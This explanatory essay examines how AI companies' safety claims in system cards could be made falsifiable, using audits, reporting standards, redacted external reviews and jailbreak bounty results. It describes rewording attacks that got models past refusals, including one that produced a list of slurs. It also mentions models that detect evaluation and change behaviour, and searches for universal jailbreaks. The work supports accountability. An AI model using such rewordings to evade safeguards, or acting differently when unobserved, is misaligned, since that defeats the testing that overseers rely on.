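# Making AI companies' safety terms falsifiable

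## What makes a safety claim falsifiable

When an AI company releases a new model, it usually publishes a document the same day describing how it tested the model, what the model can do, where it fails and which safeguards surround it. In this document or the announcement that links to it, the company often says that it red-teamed the model (attacked it on purpose to find weaknesses), that the model is aligned (roughly, that it behaves as its developers intend), that the deployment is secure, or that humans oversee it. People act on these claims. Whether anyone could show that a claim is wrong depends on how the company words it and what it lets outsiders see.

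### Model cards and system cards

The documents descend from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which proposed that developers attach a record of one to two pages to each machine-learning model they release. The proposal was meant for small models with a single task, and the paper's two sample cards cover a smile detector for photographs and a toxic-comment classifier. It was motivated by concern that models make more errors for some groups of people than for others. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face, and the documentation of the time contained very little about such failures. A model card would therefore give the model's version, its intended and out-of-scope uses, the evaluation data, the reasons for choosing each metric, and separate results for different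 groups of people. The intended readers included engineers, policymakers, and the people a model affects, who might use the card to "pursue remedies."

For large language models, the model card has been extended into the system card, which also covers the product around the model, such as the filters that screen requests (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026, *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*). OpenAI and Anthropic now publish such documents with their releases. Names for them vary, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, calls them all "model reports". It notes that companies cite the test results to support claims about how risky a model is, which is a more demanding use than the smile detector's card had.

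A company may report its model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, and then add that the model is safe enough to release, a step that is easy to miss. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) calls the score descriptive and the conclusion normative. It reserves the term "frontier AI safety claim" for published assertions about highly capable models that are likely to inform governance, standards or procurement. Many readers already use test results this way. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) found benchmark scores used in marketing, procurement guidelines and policy debate. *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford policy brief (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), points to Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, under which benchmark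 performance helps to decide a model's risk class. Few of these readers can rerun a test, so they have to rely on the wording of the claim.

### Falsifiable, checkable, verified, true

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show that it is false, even if nobody has made that observation or is in a position to make it. A falsifiable claim is also checkable if someone outside the company has the access needed to make that observation. Verifying a claim means looking and finding good evidence for it. A claim can be true without being falsifiable, checkable or verified.

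Vishwarupe and colleagues discuss the sample claim "Our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on HarmBench." HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests for testing whether models refuse. The claim is falsifiable because a rerun that found a rate of 70 percent would contradict it. But to rerun the test properly, an outsider needs the exact prompts, the model version and the rules for what counts as a refusal, and companies typically withhold some of these. An outsider who gets 70 percent then cannot tell whether the company's figure is wrong or the two tests differ.

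A second sample claim is that an external red team "found no CBRN uplift above threshold." CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and uplift is the extra help a model gives someone trying to make one. This claim is also falsifiable, because a result above the threshold would contradict it, but it is harder to check than the first. Companies almost never publish the test protocol or the reasoning behind the threshold, so outsiders can't repeat the test or judge whether the threshold is sensible.

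Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, defined verifiable claims as falsifiable statements on which evidence and argument can bear. They complained that claims about AI development are often too vague to assess with the limited information in public. Clearer writing would fix the vagueness, but outsiders would still need access to more information. Brundage and his co-authors also acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified at all. Moshood and colleagues found that prompting alone can test only about half of the safety claims in two recent system cards.

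### Claims of existence and claims of absence

The twentieth-century philosopher Karl Popper argued that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes the asymmetry his argument starts from, between proving and refuting a general claim. No number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, because the next swan may be black, but one genuine exception refutes the claim. A claim that something exists can instead be proved by one instance, but an unsuccessful search disproves it only if the search covered every place the thing could be.

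The claim "We red-teamed the model" is true if at least one session took place, even if it was a single tester working for an afternoon. To refute it, a critic would have to show that nobody ever attacked the model on the company's behalf, which would take a nearly complete record of the staff's work. Weaknesses found after release do not refute the claim either, because a tester can red-team a model and still miss flaws.

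A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is one method that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. One working method would refute the claim that no universal jailbreak exists, but even ten thousand hours of failed attempts would not prove it. A company would therefore do better to report only its search (who looked, for how long, and with what tools). Likewise, when Moshood and colleagues find no counterexample to a claim in their own testing, they record that and do not call the claim verified.

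"The model has no hidden objective" has the same logical form, but a counterexample may leave no trace in behavior. If a model pursued a goal of its own only when it judged that nobody was testing it, its answers under test would match those of a model with no such goal. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, in a passage that Vishwarupe and colleagues quote, concludes that models now distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behavior accordingly. Evidence might have to come from the training process or from the model's internal computations, which outsiders seldom see. Researchers would also have to agree on what pattern in that evidence counts as an objective. Until they do, it is unclear what finding would refute the claim, even with full access.

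Claims that are hard to refute are not always evasive. Moshood and colleagues quote a system-card statement that models will "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts," even without extensive jailbreaks. The statement is a candid warning, but it is very hard to prove wrong because a transcript of a model complying confirms it.

Popper added that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand." This matters in practice because an apparent counterexample may be a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions measurement error and observer bias as possible causes. Moshood and colleagues ran into this problem when they reworded harmful requests that two models had refused. Automated judges flagged 312 cases in which a model now seemed to comply, but human reviewers upheld only 19.

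Even an upheld case can leave room for dispute. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 says the model "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs," in a passage about BBQ, a benchmark for bias in question answering. A reworded prompt got the model to list slurs against Asian Americans in five out of five attempts. The researchers count this as a counterexample, and the sentence's plain wording supports them. Anthropic could reply that, in context, the sentence describes only results on BBQ, which would make the slurs irrelevant. If the sentence had named its test conditions, it would be clear whether the slurs contradict it.

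### The six parts of a claim

A company can settle most such arguments in advance by stating six things.

1. The object: which model, in which version, with which safeguards switched on. Companies update models after release and may test a version that they never sell.
2. The property: what the model does or does not do, in words concrete enough that two readers would sort the same cases the same way.
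3. The test conditions: who uses or attacks the model, with what inputs, tools, time and skill.
4. The measure: what the testers count, who or what judges each case, and how the single results combine into one figure.
5. The threshold: the value at which the claim becomes false.
6. Who can check it, with what access: whether an outsider can get the model, the test material and the scoring rules, and on what terms.

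The reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues addresses many of the same points for chemical and biological risks. Its checklist covers the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the scoring method, and the results that would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. It also covers whether the report gives falsification conditions for its conclusions and whether the company registered them before the test, which is Popper's condition.

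*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how the parts of a safety claim depend on one another, using attack success rates, the share of attacks on a model that succeed. It defines what is being measured by a triple (*s*, *D*, *C*), where *s* is the criterion for a harmful response, *D* is the distribution of requests that attackers might make, and *C* is the set of conditions under which they work. A published success rate estimates a quantity that depends on these three and on the rule for combining single attempts, so two companies that choose them differently can both report 5 percent but have measured different things.

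### Construct validity

A claim can have all six parts and still rest on a test of the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. The brief by Salaudeen and colleagues turns this idea into three questions for policymakers: what exactly is the company claiming, what did it test, and does the test support the claim? A test can measure some properties directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, but constructs such as intelligence are abstractions that it can measure only indirectly.

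The brief uses the example of GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which even experts with doctorates score about 65 percent. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The same score gives weaker support to a claim about specialized science in general, because the test leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. The brief finds that the evidence is largely missing for the claim that the model has general reasoning ability.

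The brief concentrates on capability, but its method is also meant for claims about risk and carries over easily. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that most jailbreaking studies treat safety as refusing harmful requests, an assumption that researchers increasingly question. A model that refused every request, including a nurse's question about a dose, would get a perfect score by that measure.

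### A vague sentence, one part at a time

A release post might say, "We red-teamed Model X extensively, and it is highly resistant to misuse." Almost nothing could refute this claim except proof that the red teaming never happened. Any successful attack is compatible with high resistance, and a court might well treat "highly resistant" as puffery, which is praise too vague to count as a statement of fact.

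If the claim specifies that it covers Model X as the company serves it to the public on March 1, with its default safeguards on, a test log could contradict it by showing that the red team worked on an earlier version. "Resistance to misuse" would still be as vague as before.

Adding the property gives the sentence "Model X does not write working ransomware", where ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. This addition changes the sentence more than any other. A single transcript containing ransomware that runs would refute the claim. Few companies would want to promise that much, so the remaining parts narrow it to something a company might defend.

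The claim also needs test conditions. Attackers hold ordinary customer accounts, work from a list of 500 differently worded requests for ransomware, and get ten attempts at each. Under these conditions, a success on the seventh attempt refutes the claim, and the company cannot object that the attacker was unusually persistent. The claim does not cover attackers who retrain the model.

The measure replaces "does not" with a rate, the share of the 500 requests for which at least one attempt yields code that locks the files on a test machine, as judged by two engineers. If the company reports eight such requests, or 1.6 percent, other engineers could go through the same transcripts, find twenty, and show that the figure is wrong. The measure has to specify the number of attempts because it can greatly affect the result. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others,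 the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 1 percent, the chance is about 10 percent for ten attempts and 63 percent for a hundred.

Suppose the company then adds a threshold, claiming that the rate is below 2 percent. A rerun can now refute the claim outright. If it finds 25 successes in 500, the rate is 5 percent, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 3.4 to 7.3 percent, entirely above the threshold. If it finds 12, the rate is 2.4 percent, but the interval runs from about 1.4 to 4.1 percent, so the result doesn't settle whether the claim is true of ransomware requests in general, beyond these 500. This is why McCaslin and colleagues ask for uncertainty measures and the number of runs along with the score.

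Without the last part, access, only the company could rerun the test, because it holds the list of requests on its servers and can close the account of anyone who asks for ransomware thousands of times. Access means that any registered researcher may have the list and the judging rules and may run the test without penalty. Where publication would be dangerous, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose confidential review by a panel or approved auditors. If that is also impossible, they would let the company mention the result as context but not use it to justify a release.

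The finished sentence is falsifiable and checkable, but it covers only ransomware, so Model X could satisfy it and still help with fraud. A precise claim can also be worthless. Chouldechova and colleagues show this with a deliberately silly definition, under which a response is undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus." A company could state all six parts of a claim using this definition, let anyone check it, and pass without making anyone safer. A threshold of 90 percent on the ransomware test would be nearly as worthless. A falsifiable claim may also be false. The sentence about Model X could fail the first time someone reruns the test, while "highly resistant to misuse" is too vague to fail, which gives a company some reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

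## Audits of the claims in model and system cards

Several groups of researchers have read model and system cards sentence by sentence and counted the claims that an outsider could check. The share ranges from a fifth to a half, depending on the study. One group also ran tests to see which claims failed.

### From 178 sentences to six contradicted claims

In October 2026, Moshood and colleagues at Oregon State University published a study of the system cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Their method, LEST, treats each of the company's own sentences as a specification the model should meet, then looks for prompts that would show the model failing to meet it. Safety testing usually starts from a benchmark instead. The study covered three areas: mental health and self-harm, violent and other harmful content, and fairness and bias.

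Software extracted 178 candidate sentences from the two documents. Three of the researchers then independently decided which were claims, and they kept 56. Their rules exclude any sentence that mainly describes a test, a policy or a plan, so "we red-teamed the model" would probably not have counted. The study's figures therefore mostly cover statements about what a model does.

The researchers then checked whether prompting the model could produce evidence for or against each claim. It could for 29 of the 56. Of the other 27 claims, 18 concern internal behavior or an evaluation that no customer can repeat, and six concern a single component, such as a filter, apart from the rest of the system. No prompt could objectively settle the last three. More of Anthropic's claims were testable than OpenAI's (20 of 31 against 9 of 25). OpenAI's claims were all about violent or harmful content, but the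 gap is even wider within that area (5 of 6 for Anthropic against 9 of 25 for OpenAI), though six claims are too few to support a strong conclusion.

The researchers took 97 requests from SORRY-Bench, a public collection of 440 prompts that a model should refuse, and matched them to the claims by majority vote. Only 17 of the 29 testable claims had a relevant request. A request did not count as relevant just because it shared a topic with a claim. For example, a request for suicide methods would not test a claim that the model supports users in distress.

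For 11 of the 29 claims, the researchers judged that a model would contradict the claim if it refused a request and then complied with a reworded version. Nine of these 11 claims had a matching request. The researchers agreed least on whether such a lapse would count against a claim. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.457 on this judgment, compared with 0.912 on whether a sentence was a claim at all. Three people using written criteria often disagreed about what would refute a published sentence, which suggests that the companies had not made it clear.

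Next, a program reworded the 97 requests. It swapped synonyms, added or removed adjectives, paraphrased, changed "I" to "a person", and replaced one social group with another. The researchers put the resulting 1,836 variants to both models. Claude had refused 94 of the original requests and GPT-5.5 had refused 93. Automated judges flagged the 312 apparent failures already mentioned, and human reviewers confirmed 19 of them. In 159 of the 312 cases, the rewording had removed the harmful intent, so the model was right to answer. The 19 are a minimum, because nobody reviewed the responses that the automated judges had classed as refusals.

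The 19 failures contradict six of the nine system card claims, but the paper's breakdown by topic makes this result look fragile. Four of the six claims are about Claude and mental health, a topic on which Claude had only one confirmed failure, so a single reworded request must account for all four. The contradiction of a fifth claim, about bias, also rests on one request. Claude's six confirmed failures on violent and harmful content contradict no claims, because none of them began from a request that tests either of the two claims on that topic. The number of contradicted claims therefore depends at least as much on how broadly a company words its claims as on how often its model fails.

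The companies could also object that the researchers queried both models without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product places before the user's message. A system card covers the product too, and it might have behaved differently.

### A bias claim and a list of slurs

The bias claim, which a list of slurs against Asian Americans supposedly refuted, comes from the passage about BBQ. The clause that Moshood and his co-authors rely on seems to support them on its own, but the full sentence does not.

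BBQ gives a model a short scene with people from different social groups and asks a multiple-choice question about them. In some scenes the text contains the answer, and in others the correct choice is that nobody can tell. Claude sometimes declined to choose even though the scene contained the answer. Anthropic wrote that this type of error "reduces informativeness but does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs." As worded, the claim covers only these abstentions, so it would not be refuted if Claude wrote a list of slurs, which BBQ never asks for. A rerun of BBQ would refute it if Claude's unnecessary abstentions turned out to favor some groups over others.

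Moshood and colleagues acknowledge the BBQ context but read the final clause as a general statement about the model. Many readers would do the same, especially if they saw the clause in a summary.

Claude refused to list slurs against Black people but complied every time when asked about Asian Americans. However, the wording of the request changed along with the group. The original asked for the most offensive slurs "I can use", while the variant asked what slurs "will be used", which could pass for a request for a warning. The example is therefore decent evidence that Claude's refusals are inconsistent, but poor evidence that Anthropic's sentence is false. Without it, the tally would be five claims out of eight, four of them resting on the same request.

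### Three more counts

Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* uses a stricter standard, under which a reader must be able to validate a claim using only what the company released with it. He scored 61 claims from 16 publications by 12 developers on a six-field rubric and found 21 percent, or about 13 claims, directly verifiable. The rest failed mainly because of ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test, or lack of access to the setting in which the company ran it. Of these problems, editing alone could fix only the ambiguous wording. Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and with only 61 claims, the percentage could easily move by ten points in a larger sample.

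In the largest count, *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims on a three-point scale and found 38.1 percent well supported and 20.1 percent unsubstantiated. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3 percent well supported and 28.1 percent unsubstantiated. The sample consists of 68 model cards from Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model, and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project at Stanford. It therefore mixes developers' descriptions of their own models with reports by outside evaluators, and has little bearing on the long system cards of the leading companies.

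In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues identified 74 claims in the system card that OpenAI published for GPT-5 in August 2025, and inferred 22 requirements that the claims seemed meant to satisfy. They did not calculate a pass rate. The evidence is spread very unevenly, with 29 of the 74 claims bearing on chemical and biological capabilities and only one supporting the requirement that GPT-5 be fair.

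To do this, the researchers had to decide what OpenAI's words meant. OpenAI defines "deception" and "jailbreak" in the card, but the researchers had to supply their own definitions of "safeguard", "violent attack" and "sycophantic behavior", taking the last from Wikipedia. One requirement is in effect a promise to keep researching users' emotional dependency, so no behavior of the model could contradict it. At least six of the 22 requirements only compare GPT-5 with earlier models, for instance on hallucinations or resistance to jailbreaks. Outsiders can check such a claim if they still have access to the old model, but it could be true even if both models performed badly. Some of the vagueness may come from the researchers, because they, not OpenAI, worded the requirements.

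### Why the percentages differ

The three pass rates answer three different questions.

| Study | Documents | Question asked of each claim | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshood and colleagues | 2 system cards, three safety topics | Could prompting the model yield evidence about it? | 52% of 56 |
| Chaudhury | 16 publications by 12 developers | Can a reader validate it from the material released with it? | 21% of 61 |
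| Mahule | 68 Hugging Face cards, 24 HELM reports | How well supported is it? | 38% of 412 (safety claims: 26%) |

Whether outsiders can test a claim is separate from how well the company supports it. Suppose a company writes, without evidence, that its model never gives instructions for making ransomware. Anyone with an account can try to refute that, so the claim would pass the first test even though it is unsubstantiated. A sample claim from Vishwarupe and colleagues says that training on human feedback cut a model's toxic outputs by 80 percent compared with the untrained version. A company could document this at length and earn a good rating for support. But customers can't prompt the untrained version, so the claim would fail the first test, and without the test materials it would also fail the second.

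None of the percentages is an estimate of how many claims are true. They also weigh all claims equally, so a sentence about arithmetic scores counts as much as one about biological weapons. Vishwarupe and his co-authors argue that this hides the worst of the problem. They say that researchers in most of machine learning expect more disclosure for more important results, but that in frontier AI safety, companies release the least material for the claims that matter most. They call this an "evidential inversion". The low score of safety claims in Mahule's sample fits this argument, although few of those cards describe frontier models.

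The best evidence on the leading companies is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta all scored in the middle. Wan, Klyman and colleagues suspect that these five companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain nothing from a very good one.

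Three of the indicators measure whether a company publishes the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat its tests of capabilities, risks and safeguards. The index found that companies usually report many test results but often give too little detail to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. If a model was trained on the questions, a high score may show only that it memorized the answers.

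The previous year's average was 58, but the researchers have since rewritten many of the indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, so the two averages don't measure the same thing. The drop therefore doesn't show that companies in general have become more secretive, though some have. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies that filled in their own transparency reports also scored higher than those for which the researchers had to search for information, so the index partly measures willingness to fill in a report.

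Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, does not solve the problem either. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all publish theirs, and they averaged 30. Anyone can run their models, but repeating the companies' tests also requires the test materials.

### Reporting standards

The STREAM standard by McCaslin and colleagues is a checklist for closing such gaps, but so far it covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological risk. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied it to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). All three had helped write the standard, but they sent their scores to the companies for comment before finishing.

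No report came close to meeting every criterion. On their best-documented benchmarks, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, the Claude Opus 4 report 11 of 23, and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report 5 of 19. However, the companies left out different things, and 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met in at least one report, so a company could improve considerably just by copying what its competitors disclose.

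Two of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, which looks like no progress. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, the nonprofit that built the test, required models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and his co-authors added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others.

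There were seven criteria that no company met, including a concrete statement of what evidence would have falsified the report's conclusions. OpenAI and Anthropic had some of what they needed to write one. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" internally, and Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark. But Anthropic did not explain how it would combine results across benchmarks, so readers could not tell how many thresholds the model would have to cross to change the company's verdict. A company might reply that judging risk requires weighing uncertain evidence as a whole, and that a fixed rule would be falsely precise. Reed and colleagues accept much of this. They ask only that a company publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk than it expects, and they would let it revise its interpretation later.

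These reports date from spring 2025, before the standard existed, and the researchers had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. The reports' scores are a baseline and do not assess the system cards of late 2026.

STREAM covers how a company tested in more detail than who did the testing. *Audit Cards* by Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposes that an evaluation come with a card recording who the evaluators were, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, what protected the process from interference, and who reviewed the result. "External experts found no serious problems" is a much weaker statement if the experts had two days and a paid contract, and readers usually can't tell whether they did.

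### Secrecy and confidential review

One objection to full disclosure is that it would help attackers. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon consists of questions about making one, and attackers could use a file of successful jailbreaks until the company fixes them. Publication can also spoil a harmless test, because later models may be trained on its questions.

The objection is sound for some material, but it gives no reason to withhold the number of questions, the margin of error or the human baseline. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example question with the dangerous details blacked out, as OpenAI has done before. Under STREAM, a company that withholds an item for security reasons can still get credit for it if an independent party has seen it and vouches for it.

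Vishwarupe and colleagues build a three-tier disclosure scheme on that idea. Public disclosure is the default, and a claim backed by public evidence can carry its ordinary weight. In the second tier, the panel would review the evidence confidentially, as already described, and state publicly whether it is adequate. In the third, even the panel can't see the evidence, so the claim may serve only as context, like the 90 days of monitoring without an escalating incident in their invented example.

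For every claim, the authors would also have to state which version of the model they tested, in what environment, with which other components running, and what uncertainty remained. A rule like that would have forced Anthropic to tie its claim about BBQ results to that benchmark.

The scheme's designers admit two weaknesses. First, few people are qualified to sit on the panel, and many of them have worked with the companies. The proposal therefore limits membership to unaffiliated academics and staff of government AI safety institutes, and excludes anyone who has collaborated with the company in the past five years. Second, the pilot would handle at most five papers a year. A third weakness seems more serious here, because the rules would bind only papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and companies publish system cards on their own websites. Vishwarupe and his co-authors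 hope that companies want the prestige of peer review enough to comply, but a company can release a model without peer review.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, calls for outside auditors to examine AI companies themselves, with deep access to non-public information. It grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification designed to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Like "red-teamed", "independently audited" can mean many things, so readers would need to know the level to judge how much to trust a favorable verdict.

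### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic has begun to try something similar. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, now had "employee-like access." Anthropic explained that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

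METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, showed three weeks later how that authority works. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

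Earlier reviews had gone more smoothly. METR (2025) examined Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no company had redacted anything important to the conclusions except where noted. The difference in November may be mostly due to the subject, since a company's rivals would like to know how fast its research is moving.

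Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This reason concerns competitors, so the case for keeping pathogen questions secret does not support it. It may still be a good reason if faster AI development is itself dangerous. But it also suits Anthropic's commercial interest, and readers cannot judge how much each motive influenced the redactions.

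Confidential review works best when the hidden evidence is clear, because any competent reviewer would then reach the same verdict. Here, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were uncertain about it, so the public has to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. Review also arrives too late to affect first impressions. METR's list of publications dates its reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report to October 20 and November 5.

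Even so, the access revealed differences between the public and private versions of that August report that no outsider could have found. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

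The public sentence included a threshold, which most safety claims lack, and it may well have been true, but it gave no margin of error. Including one would have shown readers in August that Anthropic could not rule out having exceeded its own threshold, without revealing anything about how it measured the speedup.

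## "Red-teamed": what a report of adversarial testing asserts

Red teaming is much older than AI. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea back hundreds of years to warfare and religion, and the name to the US military of the 1960s, where a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. Computer security later adopted the term. In that field, a red team imitates a real attacker and tries to get into a building or a network, according to *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, an explainer from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University.

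In AI, "red teaming" often means only typing prompts. At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, thousands of people tried to make eight language models misbehave, for instance by getting them to confidently give a wrong answer to a math problem. CSET notes that some experts consider this closer to stress testing than to red teaming in the older sense.

### Four definitions

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" and added that dedicated teams using adversarial methods do most of this work. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* from NIST, the US standards institute, includes the first part of that definition but not the part about adversarial methods.

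The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, describes red teaming in its *Issue Brief* as a structured process for probing AI systems and products for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. *AI Red Teaming*, a post by Spring and Bawa for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines it as "the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems". An employee who attacks her own company's model is therefore red teaming by NIST's definition and the Forum's, but not by CISA's. None of the four definitions sets a minimum effort, specifies what counts as a failure, or requires anyone to publish the results.

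The Forum's examples differ greatly. OpenAI recruited 41 outside experts to test GPT-4. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity specialists, and Google DeepMind had one language model write test questions for another. More than 20 Microsoft specialists tested GPT-4 as a bare model, and more than 50 later tested it inside Bing Chat. The second round found new risks beyond those listed in the first, so it matters whether a company red-teamed the model or the product.

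### Three claims in one word

A company that calls a model red-teamed may mean that testing took place, that the testers found nothing serious, or that the model resists attack. An afternoon of testing is enough to make the first claim true. The second covers only the tests that were run, so anyone with the test log could refute it by pointing to a serious finding, if the company had defined "serious" beforehand. The third also covers attackers the company has never encountered, and a single successful attack could refute it.

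Most readers want to know about the third claim, but a company can offer only the other two as evidence for it, and that evidence is weak. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), failing to find risks does not mean that they are low, because red teams often miss flaws, particularly when they have little access or few resources. The team's makeup, instructions and tools, and the number of rounds of testing, can all change the result.

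Companies made all three kinds of claim in 2026. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes testing that includes "red teaming of our models and products", which asserts only that red teaming took place. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* is more careful in one respect, because it labels a list of safety scores as coming from automated evaluations and "not human evaluation or red teaming".

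In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI called its safeguard testing "more intensive than for any earlier release" and reported using over 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. The figure adds a quantity to the claim that testing took place, but it doesn't show how good the search was, because a poor search can use as much computing as a good one.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* makes a claim of the third kind about the next model, that Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT‑5.6 Sol". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives figures for one area. On the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. A rerun could contradict those figures, but the gap could shrink a good deal before "significantly" became false.

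Anthropic made a claim of the second kind when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It wrote that an outside bug bounty, a program that pays people for finding flaws, had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing."

### What zero failures can support

A standard way to turn a clean test record into a claim about the failure rate is to find the highest rate still reasonably compatible with that record. Suppose each attack succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* attacks all fail is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). When *p* is small, this is approximately 3/*n*, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*.

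If a test records no successful attacks in *n* trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The bound is about 3 percent after 100 such trials, and 3,000 support the claim "under 1 in 1,000". If the judge misses a quarter of the successful attacks, the bound rises to 4/*n*, and the same 3,000 trials support only "under 1 in 750".

Even at a rate of 1 in 1,000, an attacker who tries 3,000 times has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

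The bound assumes independent trials drawn from the same pool of attacks that the system will meet in use. That is reasonable for light bulbs from one production line, but attackers learn from each refusal and share what works, so their hundredth attempt may be far better than their first. Suppose a filter stops every known kind of attack but has one gap that nobody has thought of. Testers could run 3,000 known attacks without a success, and the bound would be correct for those kinds of attack, but someone who later found the gap could get through every time and share the method.

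Repetition weakens the evidence too. If 3,000 attempts are small variations on 30 ideas, a company may learn little more from them than from 30 trials, and 30 clean trials leave an upper bound of nearly 10 percent.

### The Fable 5 bounty

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic gave Fable 5 extra safeguards for public release. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen the conversation, block work on cyberattacks, and usually hand blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports several attempts to defeat the cyber safeguards.

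| Testers | What they attacked | Stated effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions and some steps of longer tasks, but no reliable completion of a long task |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
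| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions, hours not given | No jailbreaks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two efforts of about five days each | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Model not specified | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | No success |
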